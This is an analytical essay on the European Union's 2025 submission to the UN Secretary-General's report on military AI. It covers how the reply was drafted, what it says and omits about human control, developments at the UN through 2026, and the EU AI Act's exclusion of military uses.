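# The EU's 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General's report on military AI (A/80/78)

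## The UN's request for views and how the EU came to answer it

In April 2025 the European Union (EU) sent the United Nations (UN) a statement of about two pages on artificial intelligence (AI) in the military domain. Besides weapons, this includes AI that armed forces use to sift surveillance data, advise commanders, plan supplies, predict when equipment will need repair and defend their networks. The statement, *Joint EU Reply to UNGA Resolution 79/239* ("UNGA" is the UN General Assembly), answered a request sent to every government. It appears in the UN Secretary-General's 151-page report, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (A/80/78, 2025), alongside replies from 31 countries. Nine of those replies came from EU members: Austria, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands and Spain.

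### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly first considered military AI at the session that opened in 2024, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Smaller groups of states had already discussed it outside the UN. The Assembly then adopted resolution 79/239, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024). The Netherlands and South Korea proposed it, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted UN resolution on the implications of artificial intelligence in military domain* notes, and 22 states put their names to the draft in October 2024.

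The draft went first to the committee that handles disarmament, which approved it by 165 votes to 2 with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. On 24 December 2024 the full Assembly adopted it by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. The UN General Assembly's voting record has Russia and North Korea against, and Belarus, Ethiopia, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstaining. (Russia and Iran sent replies to the Secretary-General all the same.)

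All 27 EU members voted in favour, and the UN General Assembly's record of the draft lists all 27 among its sponsors. The members therefore agreed that the UN should take up the subject, but voting for the resolution did not commit any state to a position on the harder question of what the UN should do about it.

Most of the resolution is cautious. The Assembly affirmed that international law applies to military AI at every stage from design to decommissioning, and did not address civilian AI. It mentioned safeguards relating to "human judgment and control over the use of force", but did not specify how much control it meant. Paragraphs 7 and 8 are the most relevant here.

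In paragraph 7, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states on how military AI could help or harm international peace and security. He was to write a report summarising those views and cataloguing existing and emerging proposals for rules, and attach the views in an annex. In paragraph 8, the Assembly asked him to invite views from international and regional organisations, the International Committee of the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and to attach those too, in the language in which he received them.

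In paragraph 7, the Assembly also asked for a "specific focus on areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems" (weapons that select and attack targets without further human action). A group of governmental experts in Geneva has led talks on those weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, and the Secretary-General had reported on them separately in 2024. The Assembly said it wanted the two discussions to complement each other.

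The Assembly asked states to focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, but they were still free to discuss them. Several restated their positions on these weapons, and several argued that any discussion of military AI had to include them. The instruction still matters for reading the EU's text, because a government or bloc that wrote little about autonomous weapons was doing what the Assembly had asked, and its brevity does not show that it had no position.

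### Three earlier initiatives

The resolution built on earlier commitments. The replies repeatedly mention three sets of them, all non-binding and all started by individual governments.

REAIM, short for Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, is a series of summits that the Netherlands began in 2023 and South Korea continued in 2024. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups attend. The two summits produced a Call to Action and a Blueprint for Action, which call for states to use military AI in line with international law and to keep humans responsible for it. Neither text binds the states that endorsed it. Spain was to host the third summit in September 2025, but Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that it was postponed to February 2026.

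The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at that first summit in The Hague, as Ukraine recalled in its reply to the UN. The declaration is not legally binding. States that endorse it accept a list of good practices, such as legal reviews, testing, operator training and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

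The third is the Paris Declaration on Maintaining Human Control in AI-enabled Weapon Systems, made at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit that France hosted on 10 and 11 February 2025. It is narrower, covering weapons rather than military AI in general, and its central pledge is that humans will keep control of them. It too is only a political commitment.

Some states told the Secretary-General that such initiatives, though useful, could fragment the discussion. Others complained that the outcomes ignored the views of some of the states concerned. This complaint has some merit, because a summit's hosts choose the format and much of the agenda, whereas every UN member has a seat in the General Assembly.

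### From the request to the report

On 12 February 2025, the day after the Paris summit closed, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs sent a note verbale (a formal diplomatic letter) to all member and observer states. It wrote separately to the organisations and experts that paragraph 8 covers. The deadline for replies was 11 April, 58 days later. Replies that missed it would appear on the Office's website but not in the report. The EU's reply is dated 11 April.

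The Secretary-General's report followed on 5 June. In their chapter of the 2026 yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin describe it as the first report on military AI published by any Secretary-General. It has three parts, which carry different authority.

The report's summary of states' views rarely attributes a view to a particular state. On whether the world needs new law, for instance, "some States" preferred a legally binding framework, while "others" saw no need for new legal measures at present. The UN Secretary-General offers the summary "without prejudice to their individual positions", so its statements should not be attributed to any particular government. The views of individual contributors, such as France and the EU, are in the annexes.

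Next come the Secretary-General's own conclusions, and here the tone changes. He called machines with the power and discretion to take human lives "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". He urged nuclear-armed states to agree that humans alone will decide on nuclear use, and warned about civilian AI finding its way into military systems. He also recommended that states take steps towards a dedicated UN process on military AI. These are his views. States had disagreed on precisely that last point, some of them proposing an open-ended working group and others calling a new process inappropriate for now. (The Assembly later agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026.)

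The annexes make up most of the document. Annex I contains the replies of 31 member states, followed by the EU's reply under a separate heading. Annex II contains the replies to the invitation in paragraph 8: twelve from civil society, three from the scientific community, and one each from Microsoft, the International Committee of the Red Cross and a regional body.

### Why the EU's text stands with the states

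Based on the wording of resolution 79/239, one would expect to find the EU in Annex II. The EU is a regional organisation with observer status at the UN, not a member state or an observer state, and the Assembly dealt with regional organisations in paragraph 8. The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty body of the African Union, replied on the same day as the EU and appears in Annex II.

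The Secretary-General gives no reason for the difference in A/80/78. The most likely explanation is an older decision, General Assembly resolution 65/276, *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations* (2011). The EU had just reorganised its diplomacy under the Lisbon Treaty. Until then, the country holding the rotating presidency of the EU's Council had spoken for the bloc at the UN. The EU's new permanent representatives lacked the full speaking rights that country had as a UN member. A first attempt to fix this failed in September 2010, when the Assembly voted 76 to 71, with 26 abstentions, to adjourn the debate. The second attempt passed in May 2011 by 180 votes to none, with 2 abstentions, according to the list of documents in *General Assembly*, from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for western Europe.

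Resolution 65/276 allows the EU to have its communications circulated "directly, and without intermediary" as documents of the Assembly, which is the right relevant to this submission. The EU may also speak among the representatives of major groups, make proposals orally and reply to criticism once per agenda item. It still sits among the observers and cannot vote, co-sponsor a resolution or put forward candidates. The Assembly will vote on an EU proposal only if a member state requests it.

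The UN Secretary-General's 2013 report *Promotion of multilateralism in the area of disarmament and non-proliferation* ties these rights to the layout of the annex. It puts the EU's reply in a separate section directly after those of governments, and its introduction explains that this is "in accordance with the modalities set out in resolution 65/276". The Assembly had asked only member states for views. A/80/78 fits this precedent of treating an EU reply as something close to a state's reply. I infer this from practice, but I know of no other explanation that fits as well.

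The EU's placement in Annex I has small practical effects. Each entry there carries a note of its original language, as documents for translation do, while Annex II reproduces its texts only in the language of submission. The Secretary-General describes the report's unattributed summary as drawn from the submissions of member and observer states, which on a strict reading excludes the EU's reply.

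Opinions differ on how much the EU gained in 2011. Serrano de Haro (2012), in *Participation of the European Union in the work of the United Nations*, saw a major breakthrough in a forum where national sovereignty still dominates. The Barcelona institute IEMed (2011) was more critical, noting in its yearbook that the EU had made its statements conditional on its member states' agreement, even on matters where the EU has powers of its own. IEMed's point is more useful for military AI, because the member states would have insisted on agreement there anyway.

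### How 27 governments agree on a text

Defence belongs to the EU's common foreign and security policy. On most EU legislation, a large enough majority of governments can outvote the rest. Foreign and security policy decisions require unanimity, with a few exceptions, and the EU treaties rule out majority voting on those with military or defence implications. A two-page reply to the UN is not a formal decision of that kind, but resolution 65/276 allows EU representatives to present only positions of the EU and its members "as agreed by them", which has much the same effect as requiring unanimity.

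Because all 27 governments must agree on the text, any of them can hold up a sentence it dislikes. With a deadline approaching, the easiest remedy is to soften or cut it. A new commitment reopens the argument, so it is safer to reuse wording that all 27 have already accepted.

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons give an idea of the differences between member states that the drafters had to work around. Bruun and colleagues report that in 2025 Austria held that the law of armed conflict already implicitly requires human control and judgement. They also cite a paper by Norway and ten EU states other than Austria, including France and Germany, for the view that the human involvement needed depends on the context of use. These positions can coexist, and both camps can accept a sentence saying that humans must keep control. They might not agree on one that says how much control is needed or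 whether existing law requires it.

An omission from a joint EU text is therefore weak evidence of any one member's opinion. One government may have objected to including the point, or nobody may have raised it. The points the text includes are better evidence, since all 27 governments had to accept them.

EU members that want to go further than the EU's submission can send their own. Paragraph 7 invited every UN member individually, and the EU's observer status does not change that. The EU's own rules also allow it. Governments endorsed these rules in October 2011, in the Council of the European Union's *EU Statements in multilateral organisations* (2011), after a long dispute over who speaks for whom. Bruxelles2's news report *End of the trench warfare between the British and the EU* (2011) quotes them. Member states may "complement" EU statements as long as they respect sincere cooperation,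 the treaty principle that members and EU institutions help each other and do not undermine common positions. The rules concern statements in meetings, but the same logic applies to written replies, so a government may add to the common position but should not contradict it.

### Who drafted the reply

No public source names the body that drafted or cleared this text. The copy in the UN's library has "FINAL" at the top and no letterhead.

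Seven weeks after its submission on military AI, the EU answered another UN request, on verifying nuclear disarmament. That answer, the *EU joint reply to UNGA Resolution 79/240* (2025), carries the letterhead of the disarmament, non-proliferation and arms export control division of the European External Action Service, the EU's diplomatic corps. The same division probably drafted the military AI submission, though the letterhead on a different document does not prove it.

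The submission probably went to the Council, where the member states' governments meet, for clearance. In *The disarmament machinery and the European Union*, part of an online course from the EU's network of non-proliferation research institutes (EUNPDC), the External Action Service official Eran Nagan explains that the EU develops its positions with member states in the Council's Working Party on Non-Proliferation and Arms Exports. The EU's missions in New York, Geneva and Vienna also coordinate.

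The working party's disarmament subgroup had two meetings at which it could have discussed the EU's reply. The first was on 18 February 2025, six days after the UN's request. Its agenda, in the Council of the European Union's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2025), included the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons but had no item on the reply. The Council of the European Union's agenda for the second meeting, on 18 March, has only a general entry on preparing for the General Assembly's disarmament committee. Delegates could have dealt with the reply under that entry, under "any other business", or by e-mail.

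## What the EU's reply says and leaves out

The EU's reply is about 650 words long, and roughly two-fifths of it concerns existing summits and declarations. The rest sets out two principles, some military benefits of AI and a shorter set of risks, and closes with one sentence on what states should do next.

### Law, control and accountability

The European Union opened with two positions that it called long-standing. One is that armed forces that use AI must comply with international law, notably the UN Charter (which restricts when states may use force), international humanitarian law (which restricts how they fight) and human rights law. Few governments would dispute this. The EU mentioned only the use of AI, whereas the General Assembly affirmed in resolution 79/239 that the law applies from design to decommissioning. The EU also did not discuss how the law applies to particular systems,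 a subject on which the Secretary-General sees important open questions.

The other position is that "human judgement and control over the use of force must always be retained". "Always" rules out exceptions, but the EU did not define judgement or control, or specify how much human involvement is enough. On an ordinary reading, judgement means that a person weighs whether to use force, and control means that a person can direct or stop it. A government could argue that an officer who switches on a missile defence system and then watches it fire has retained control. The requirement covers only the use of force, so it does not apply to AI that schedules repairs.

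Other governments used more specific phrases. According to the summary of views in A/80/78, some states favour "meaningful human control" or "context-appropriate human control and judgment", and others object that nobody has defined these concepts well enough. The EU used neither phrase in its reply and so avoided the dispute.

The EU also said that humans must remain responsible and accountable, but it did not specify which humans. They could be the operator, the commander, the minister who approved the purchase or the engineers who built the system.

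### Benefits and risks

The EU listed speed, scale and precision as benefits. AI can process large amounts of data from drones, satellites and weapons systems, which helps human operators decide faster and better. It can lower costs by improving logistics and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. It can also help forces operate at greater distances and more precisely in uncertain environments.

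The General Assembly asked about opportunities for international peace and security, but those the EU describes are mostly opportunities for armed forces. Some other governments came closer to the question by suggesting that AI could help monitor ceasefires, verify arms control agreements or protect civilians. The word "civilian" does not appear in the EU's reply, although protecting civilians is a central purpose of the humanitarian law it cites.

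The risks come from the same speed and scale. The EU wrote that AI accelerates the "OODA loop", a military term for the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. It said that misperceptions may then arise from "inconsistencies between military intentions and the analyses produced by AI-driven systems", and that AI could unintentionally contribute to escalation.

The EU did not specify whose intentions it meant. A system might wrongly identify an opponent's exercise as preparation for an attack. It might also lead a country's own forces to act in ways their commanders did not intend, and the opponent might then misread those actions. In both cases, a faster cycle leaves less time to notice the mistake before the other side responds.

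This account of how a crisis could escalate is plausible, but it covers only some of the ways military AI could cause harm. The EU did not mention systems that malfunction, attackers who tamper with them or operators who trust them too much. It twice listed precision as a benefit without questioning that claim.

### A test case: more targets than an officer can check

Suppose an army uses a decision support system, software that sifts surveillance data and recommends what to attack. The system proposes 40 targets an hour, and an officer must approve each strike. A proper check takes 15 minutes, because she must establish whether the target is military, how many civilians the strike might harm and whether another method would spare them. At that rate she can check four targets an hour, while approving all 40 would leave her 90 seconds for each.

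The numbers are invented, but armies already use software of this kind. Klare (2026) writes in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that US forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during airstrikes between February and April 2026.

The EU's reply easily settles parts of this case. International law applies to every strike. The army may not remove the officer and let the software fire by itself. If a strike is unlawful, a person must be held accountable.

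It is much less clear whether 90 seconds is enough. The officer still presses the button, so a person formally retains control, but she may be exercising very little judgement. The EU set no minimum time for a decision and no limit on the pace of recommendations. It did not say what the officer must know about how the software reached its result. It also did not address whether selecting the candidates is already part of the use of force, which matters because the officer never sees the options the software discarded. If she approves a school by mistake, the EU's wording does not settle whether the blame falls on her or on the commander who demanded 40 decisions an hour.

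The EU acknowledged in its reply that speed makes it harder to achieve "the objective of retaining human judgement and control". Calling human control an objective is weaker than the wording near the start of the reply, where the EU wrote that states "must always" retain it. The change may be accidental, but a strict requirement would oblige an army to slow down or assign more officers, whereas commanders can weigh an objective against the military advantage of striking faster.

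The International Committee of the Red Cross gave a more usable answer in its reply to the UN, writing that humans must determine whether the attacks they plan, decide upon or execute are lawful. An officer who has not had time to do so cannot properly approve the strike, so the army must accept four strikes an hour or find nine more officers. Governments at the third REAIM summit (2026) also addressed such software directly, agreeing in *Pathways to Action* that it should support human judgement and not replace it. This is more relevant to the officer's problem than anything in the EU's reply, but it also does not explain how to tell support from replacement.

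### Summits and signatures

The longest part of the reply covers REAIM, the Political Declaration and other initiatives outside the UN. The EU praised REAIM's openness to companies, researchers and civil society, and thanked Spain for organising the next summit. It wrote that all EU member states had endorsed the 2023 Call to Action and the 2024 Blueprint for Action, and that all were "signatories" to the Political Declaration.

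The reply does not list the signatories to support its claim that all 27 EU members are among them. The think tank HCSS, which runs the secretariat of REAIM's expert commission, counts 58 signatories for the Call to Action and 63 for the Blueprint. These totals are large enough to include every EU member but don't show that they do, so the claim rests on the EU's word. The EU probably knows what its own members have endorsed, but "signatories" is a strong word for states that have endorsed a non-binding political text.

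EU members were no longer unanimous on the next document, the outcome of the summit that the EU had expected in 2025. The summit took place in A Coruña on 4 and 5 February 2026, according to *Summit 2026* by Spain's Foreign Ministry. Reuters reported, in an article carried by ThePrint, that only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the outcome, a list of 20 principles on matters such as testing, training and chains of command. By July, 45 countries had signed, according to the list in the ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

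Of those 45 states, 22 are EU members. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia are not among them, nor are the United States and China. Four of the five missing EU members border Russia, but that probably does not explain their absence, because Finland has the longest border with Russia of any EU country and endorsed the text. The missing governments may still add their names, as ten other states did after the summit. Without those five, the EU could no longer write that all its members had endorsed every REAIM outcome.

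The two versions of the reply also differ slightly. In the original, the EU welcomed an international AI summit and, separately, a "conference on responsible military AI" that France had hosted on 10 February. The UN's editors replaced the conference with the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit of 10 and 11 February. As a result, the sentence in A/80/78 seems to name the same summit twice and no longer mentions a separate event on military AI.

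Neither version mentions the Paris Declaration, which came out of the same summit. The *EU Statement on Responsible Military Use of New and Emerging Technologies*, delivered in 2025 at the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, does mention it and notes that 27 countries had endorsed it, though the EU did not claim that these were its own 27 members. The omission from the UN reply was therefore not a matter of principle, and more likely reflects the scope of the UN's request, since the declaration concerns weapons.

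### Subjects missing from the reply

The scope of the request also explains some of the other gaps, but not most. The table compares the EU's omissions with the views of other governments in A/80/78.

| Subject missing from the EU's reply | What other governments told the UN | Does the request's scope explain the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Several restated their positions | Yes, the Assembly asked for a focus on other areas |
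| The AI Act | Some described their own AI laws and strategies | Partly, as the Act excludes purely military AI |
| AI in nuclear command | Several insisted on human control over nuclear weapons | No |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Several feared that AI could help these weapons spread | No |
| Cyberattacks and disinformation | Several warned of both | Only partly, as a separate UN working group dealt with cybersecurity |
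| Bias in data and algorithms | States listed it among the technical risks | No |
| Testing | Several wanted tests throughout a system's life | No |
| Legal review of new weapons | Several stressed its importance | Only partly, as reviews also cover weapons that are not autonomous |
| A preferred UN forum | Ideas ranged from existing disarmament bodies to a new working group | No |
| Binding rules | Some wanted them and others saw no present need | No, the Assembly had asked for a catalogue of proposed rules |

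Lack of space does not explain much of what the EU's reply leaves out either. Pakistan's reply fills about five pages of the same report, while the EU's fills less than two. The EU could also have made room by shortening its passage on summits.

The EU's reply most likely leaves out testing and legal reviews for a harmless reason. Both are among the practices in the Political Declaration, which the EU called highly important. EU members had accepted these ideas elsewhere, and the drafters may have thought it enough to cite the Declaration. But readers must then look up what the EU supports, and the reply is less useful to a diplomat who wants wording for a future UN text.

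Nuclear command was probably harder for member states to agree on, because France has nuclear weapons, while Austria, Ireland and Malta have joined the treaty that bans them. All four might have accepted a sentence on keeping humans in charge of nuclear decisions, but it could easily have started a wider argument about nuclear deterrence. The subject also divides the UN as a whole. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that when the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on AI in nuclear command in November 2025, the result was 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions.

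The gaps on forums and binding rules are the most significant, because they concern what the EU wanted the UN to do. Six months later, the EU's 27 governments did agree on more definite positions for autonomous weapons. The EU's *Statement on Conventional Weapons*, delivered to the First Committee in October 2025, called for "context-appropriate" human judgement and control. It described a two-tier approach, under which states might prohibit some systems and regulate others, as a way forward. The EU also named the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons as the relevant forum and expected results there by the end of 2026.

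On military AI in general, the same statement only encourages dialogue and the exchange of best practices. This is probably because governments had discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for years, which gave the EU time to work out a position, while the UN was only starting to discuss the wider subject.

### From a request for study to talks at the UN

In its closing sentence, the EU called for states to work together on studying the effects of military AI and "possible governance frameworks". It did not mention negotiations or a deadline, and "possible" leaves open whether there should be any framework at all. Two months later, the Secretary-General went considerably further. In the final paragraph of his conclusions in A/80/78, he recommended that states take "concrete steps" during the Assembly's 2025–26 session towards a "dedicated and inclusive process" on military AI. The EU had not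 asked for anything like this, though it wrote before he made the proposal and so was not rejecting it.

By October the EU had gone somewhat further than a general call for study. Its *EU Statement* (2025), delivered to the First Committee on 27 October, welcomed A/80/78 and stated that "there is a role for the UN" in discussing the issue. The EU supported a proposal for three days of informal consultations, which would include possible next steps within the UN, although this is much less than a dedicated process. It saw these talks as adding to the discussions at REAIM and under the Political Declaration. It also warned that AI could make cyberattacks more complex and far-reaching, a risk missing from the April reply.

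The First Committee approved the consultations on 6 November by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Only two states had voted against the first resolution a year earlier, and the United States had voted for it. This time the United States voted against, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. Klare quotes the American delegation, which feared "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 5 December. It encouraged national, regional and global efforts on military AI, provided for the three-day meeting in 2026 and asked for a summary of the discussions, but did not create the process that the Secretary-General had recommended.

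The meeting took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026, without the United States. It opened with an overview of A/80/78, according to the agenda in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Participants then discussed targeting software, nuclear command and possible responses. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to a voluntary pledge to exclude AI from decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed binding measures, and participants broadly agreed only that more consultations would be useful. Klare's account of the meeting mentions no contribution from the EU.

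The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) suggests that the exchanges could lead to a more permanent forum, but warns that the number of existing initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers will make this difficult.

The EU addressed military AI again in August 2026 at the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva. Its *Statement on New types of weapons of mass destruction, Transparency in Armaments* (2026) largely repeats the 2025 reply, including the passages on data processing, maintenance and long-distance operations. Unlike in the reply, the EU called safeguards, transparency, rigorous testing and robust governance "essential", and it wanted humans to ensure that AI is "developed", as well as used, lawfully and responsibly.

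The EU also no longer mentioned that speed makes human control harder to keep, though it still warned of miscalculation and escalation. It said more about how engineers should test an officer's software, and less about the difficulty she faces when she has 90 seconds per target. Although the debate was about new types of weapons of mass destruction, the EU did not connect AI with nuclear command or with chemical or biological weapons.

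The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored a third annual resolution at the General Assembly's autumn session, according to the Korean Culture and Information Service's *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026). The Korean government's page lists "structured dialogue" as a keyword, which suggests the sponsors want something more regular than another three-day meeting. It is not yet clear whether the EU went beyond its August position during that session.

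In October 2026 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research announced a separate forum, outside the Assembly, for governments, companies and experts working on military AI, as ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports. The institute's director was vague about what the forum would do. The institute is also drafting voluntary guidelines for industry.

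## The AI Act's exclusion of military uses and the charge of inconsistency

The EU's reply to the UN did not mention its main law on AI, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The Act bans a few practices, such as some kinds of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. One of those requirements is human oversight. The Act does not apply to AI that its members' armed forces use for military purposes, even though the EU told the UN that humans must always keep control over the use of force.

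### What the exclusion covers

Article 2(3) of the AI Act (Council of the European Union, 2024) excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as they are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether a ministry or a private company is responsible for the activity.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion. If a company sells a system to both an army and a police force, the system is not exclusively military and the company must follow the Act. The words "in so far" then separate the uses, so that the Act covers the police but not the army. The exclusion depends on the purpose for which a system is sold or used. Short summaries often leave this unclear. The European Commission's website, for example, describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes.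 That wording wrongly implies that a military system would stay exempt after the police took it over.

The legislators gave their reasons for the exclusion in recital 24 of the Act's preamble. They relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which leaves national security to the member states alone. For military and defence uses, they added that defence policy has its own chapter in the treaty and is subject to public international law, which they called "the more appropriate legal framework". This last reason matters most for judging the EU's reply, because it refers military AI to international law, the subject on which the UN was asking governments for their views.

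The Act does not define military purposes. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2022) objected to this while the Act was a draft. The Commission had linked the exclusion to uses within the "exclusive remit" of the common foreign and security policy, but ECNL pointed out that the treaty provisions on that policy do not define military purposes either. The legislators later dropped the link and added defence and national security to the exclusion.

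The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). It did not change the exclusion. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows changes elsewhere in Article 2 but none in paragraph 3. The Omnibus postponed the duties for many high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

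### Four cases near the boundary

The easiest case is a company that builds the targeting software from the earlier example and sells it only to armed forces. Neither the company nor the armed forces have duties under the Act, because the sale and the use are both exclusively military.

If an army buys a commercial image-recognition product, the army's use of it falls outside the Act, even if the army does not modify the product. The company must still meet whatever rules apply to its civilian sales. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* treat "dual use" systems the same way, though they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

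The army may gain little from the company's compliance. Software that identifies people's faces at a distance is generally high-risk, but software that counts lorries in aerial photographs probably is not. If it is not, its makers did not have to design it for human oversight, even though the army could use it to look for targets.

Commentators disagree about how well the Act deals with dual-use systems. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Justinas Lingevičius of Vilnius University as saying that the Act does not explicitly address them. *Blind Spots in AI Governance* (European Student Think Tank, 2025) reads the Act as covering them. Lingevičius has a point, because Article 2(3) does not mention dual use. The details on dual use are in recital 24, which can guide a court but cannot override the article. Still, the word "exclusively"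 in the article supports the think tank's reading.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that companies serving both civilian and military markets will have to develop one version that complies with the Act and one that does not. The Act does not require this, since an army can also buy the compliant version. A company might still prefer two versions if the requirements made its product slower or more expensive, although Vogiatzoglou doubts that a separate version would pay.

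The AI Act covers a military system as soon as the police use it for law enforcement, even temporarily. This rule is clear but hard to apply. The police must make sure that the system complies and, under the Commission's guidelines, must check this before they start using it.

Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that such a check comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected data and trained the system. Some of the data may also be classified. A police force that took the rule seriously might be unable to obtain the documents it needed, and would then have to do without the system.

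It can also be unclear whether the police are enforcing the law or protecting national security. The Court of Justice includes the prevention of terrorism in national security, while the European Commission considers that the Act covers police work against threats to public security. A counter-terrorism unit could plausibly claim to be doing either kind of work. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court distinguishes the two by how serious and specific the threat is, which a company cannot know when it puts a product on the market.

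The least settled case is a general-purpose model licensed to a defence ministry. Such models, which include those behind chatbots, can perform many tasks. The military exclusion in Article 2(3) covers only "AI systems", whereas the research exclusions in the same article cover "AI systems" and "AI models". Under the Act, a model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Read literally, the military exclusion covers the ministry's finished system but not the model inside it.

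The literal reading hardly matters if the company also sells the model to the public, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models then apply anyway. These include documenting the model and, for the most powerful models, assessing and reducing large-scale risks. If the company built the model only for the ministry, the literal reading would apply a civilian law to a purely military product, which the legislators probably did not intend. The opening sentence of Article 2(3), which protects member states' powers over national security, offers a way to avoid that result, but the text does not settle the question.

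In either case, the duties for models do not include the human oversight that the Act requires for high-risk systems. The company's licence terms may therefore restrict the ministry more than the Act does. Besliu gives the American example of Anthropic, an AI company that resisted Pentagon pressure to remove safeguards against using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.

### Has the EU exempted itself from its own advice?

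The charge of inconsistency has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The EU tells other governments that humans must always keep control over the use of force.
2. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.
3. The Act exempts military systems.
4. The EU therefore asks others to meet a standard that it has not made binding on itself.

All 27 member governments accepted the EU's statement about human control, and it applies to their own armies as much as to anyone else's.

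The premise about human oversight needs more qualification. Under Article 14, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to the danger of trusting it too readily, reject its output and stop it. When a system identifies someone at a distance from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. (Governments can waive this for the police and border authorities.)

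This is much more specific than anything in the EU's reply to the UN, and it would help the officer in the earlier example. But Article 14 requires people to oversee a system, which is different from making each decision. Apart from the biometric rule, it does not require anyone to approve every result, and it sets no minimum time for doing so. An army could comply with it and still give the officer too little time. The Act therefore does not contain the standard the EU put forward at the UN, and exempting armies from the Act does not release them from that standard.

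The oversight requirement also did not yet apply to civilian companies when the EU replied in April 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, and the Omnibus postponed them shortly before that date.

The AI Act clearly exempts military uses, but defenders of the EU can argue that it had little choice. According to the European Commission, the Act is based on the EU's powers over the internal market and data protection. These powers are a weak basis for regulating how armies fight, especially as defence decisions normally require unanimity.

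However, the EU used its internal market powers for military goods in two 2009 directives, one on defence procurement and one on moving defence products between member states. The Court of Justice has also held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. Vogiatzoglou argues that the Act's national security exclusion conflicts with this case law because it extends to private companies. That argument is weaker for weapons, since the rulings mostly concern surveillance and personal data. The EU probably could not have used the Act to regulate how armies use AI, but it might have been able to regulate some of the products companies sell them. The breadth of the exclusion was therefore partly a political choice.

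Another defence of the exclusion is that armies remain subject to international humanitarian law, which binds every member state and regulates attacks more directly than the AI Act could. It also requires states to review the legality of new weapons, as Austria reminded the UN. But it has no equivalent of the Act's fines or pre-sale assessments, and governments disagree about whether it already requires human control. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify told Besliu that defence systems must also meet procurement and certification standards that are "de facto mandatory". Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX was not convinced, saying that military AI changes constantly and would need continuous monitoring.

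The charge of a double standard fails because the EU asked other governments for the same political commitment that its own members had made, and did not ask any of them to accept a binding rule. The absence of a binding rule also means that the EU was asking for little.

The critics could make the better argument that neither the AI Act nor the EU's UN submission produced a standard that would help the officer. The EU's legislators left military AI to international law when they wrote the Act, and the EU then proposed nothing at the UN more specific than existing law. The EU's later position on autonomous weapons does not help her either, because her software only recommends targets.

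In 2018 the European Parliament called for negotiations on a legally binding ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and in January 2021 it said that humans must be able to correct, halt or disable military AI. These resolutions do not bind governments, and the Parliament later approved the AI Act with its military exclusion. Ajanovic wants safeguards and independent oversight to apply during military use, not only after a system enters civilian use.

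### EU rules and advice that do reach military AI

The EU does have one binding rule on human control of weapons, which applies to the European Defence Fund, its fund for joint military research and development. Article 10(6) of Regulation 2021/697, as adopted in 2021, bars the fund from supporting lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of "meaningful human control" over selecting and engaging targets in strikes against humans. It exempts early warning systems and countermeasures for defensive purposes.

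The regulation did not need unanimity, which is probably why the EU could use a phrase here that it avoided at the UN. The rule also shows that the EU can set conditions for military AI that it funds.

But the rule covers only the fund's own money, so a member state can develop the same weapon with its national budget. The targeting software in the example would probably qualify for funding, because an officer approves each strike, even if hurriedly. According to Besliu, no EU institution has the authority to track a system once its project ends. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the fund supports research and development and "does not go further than that".

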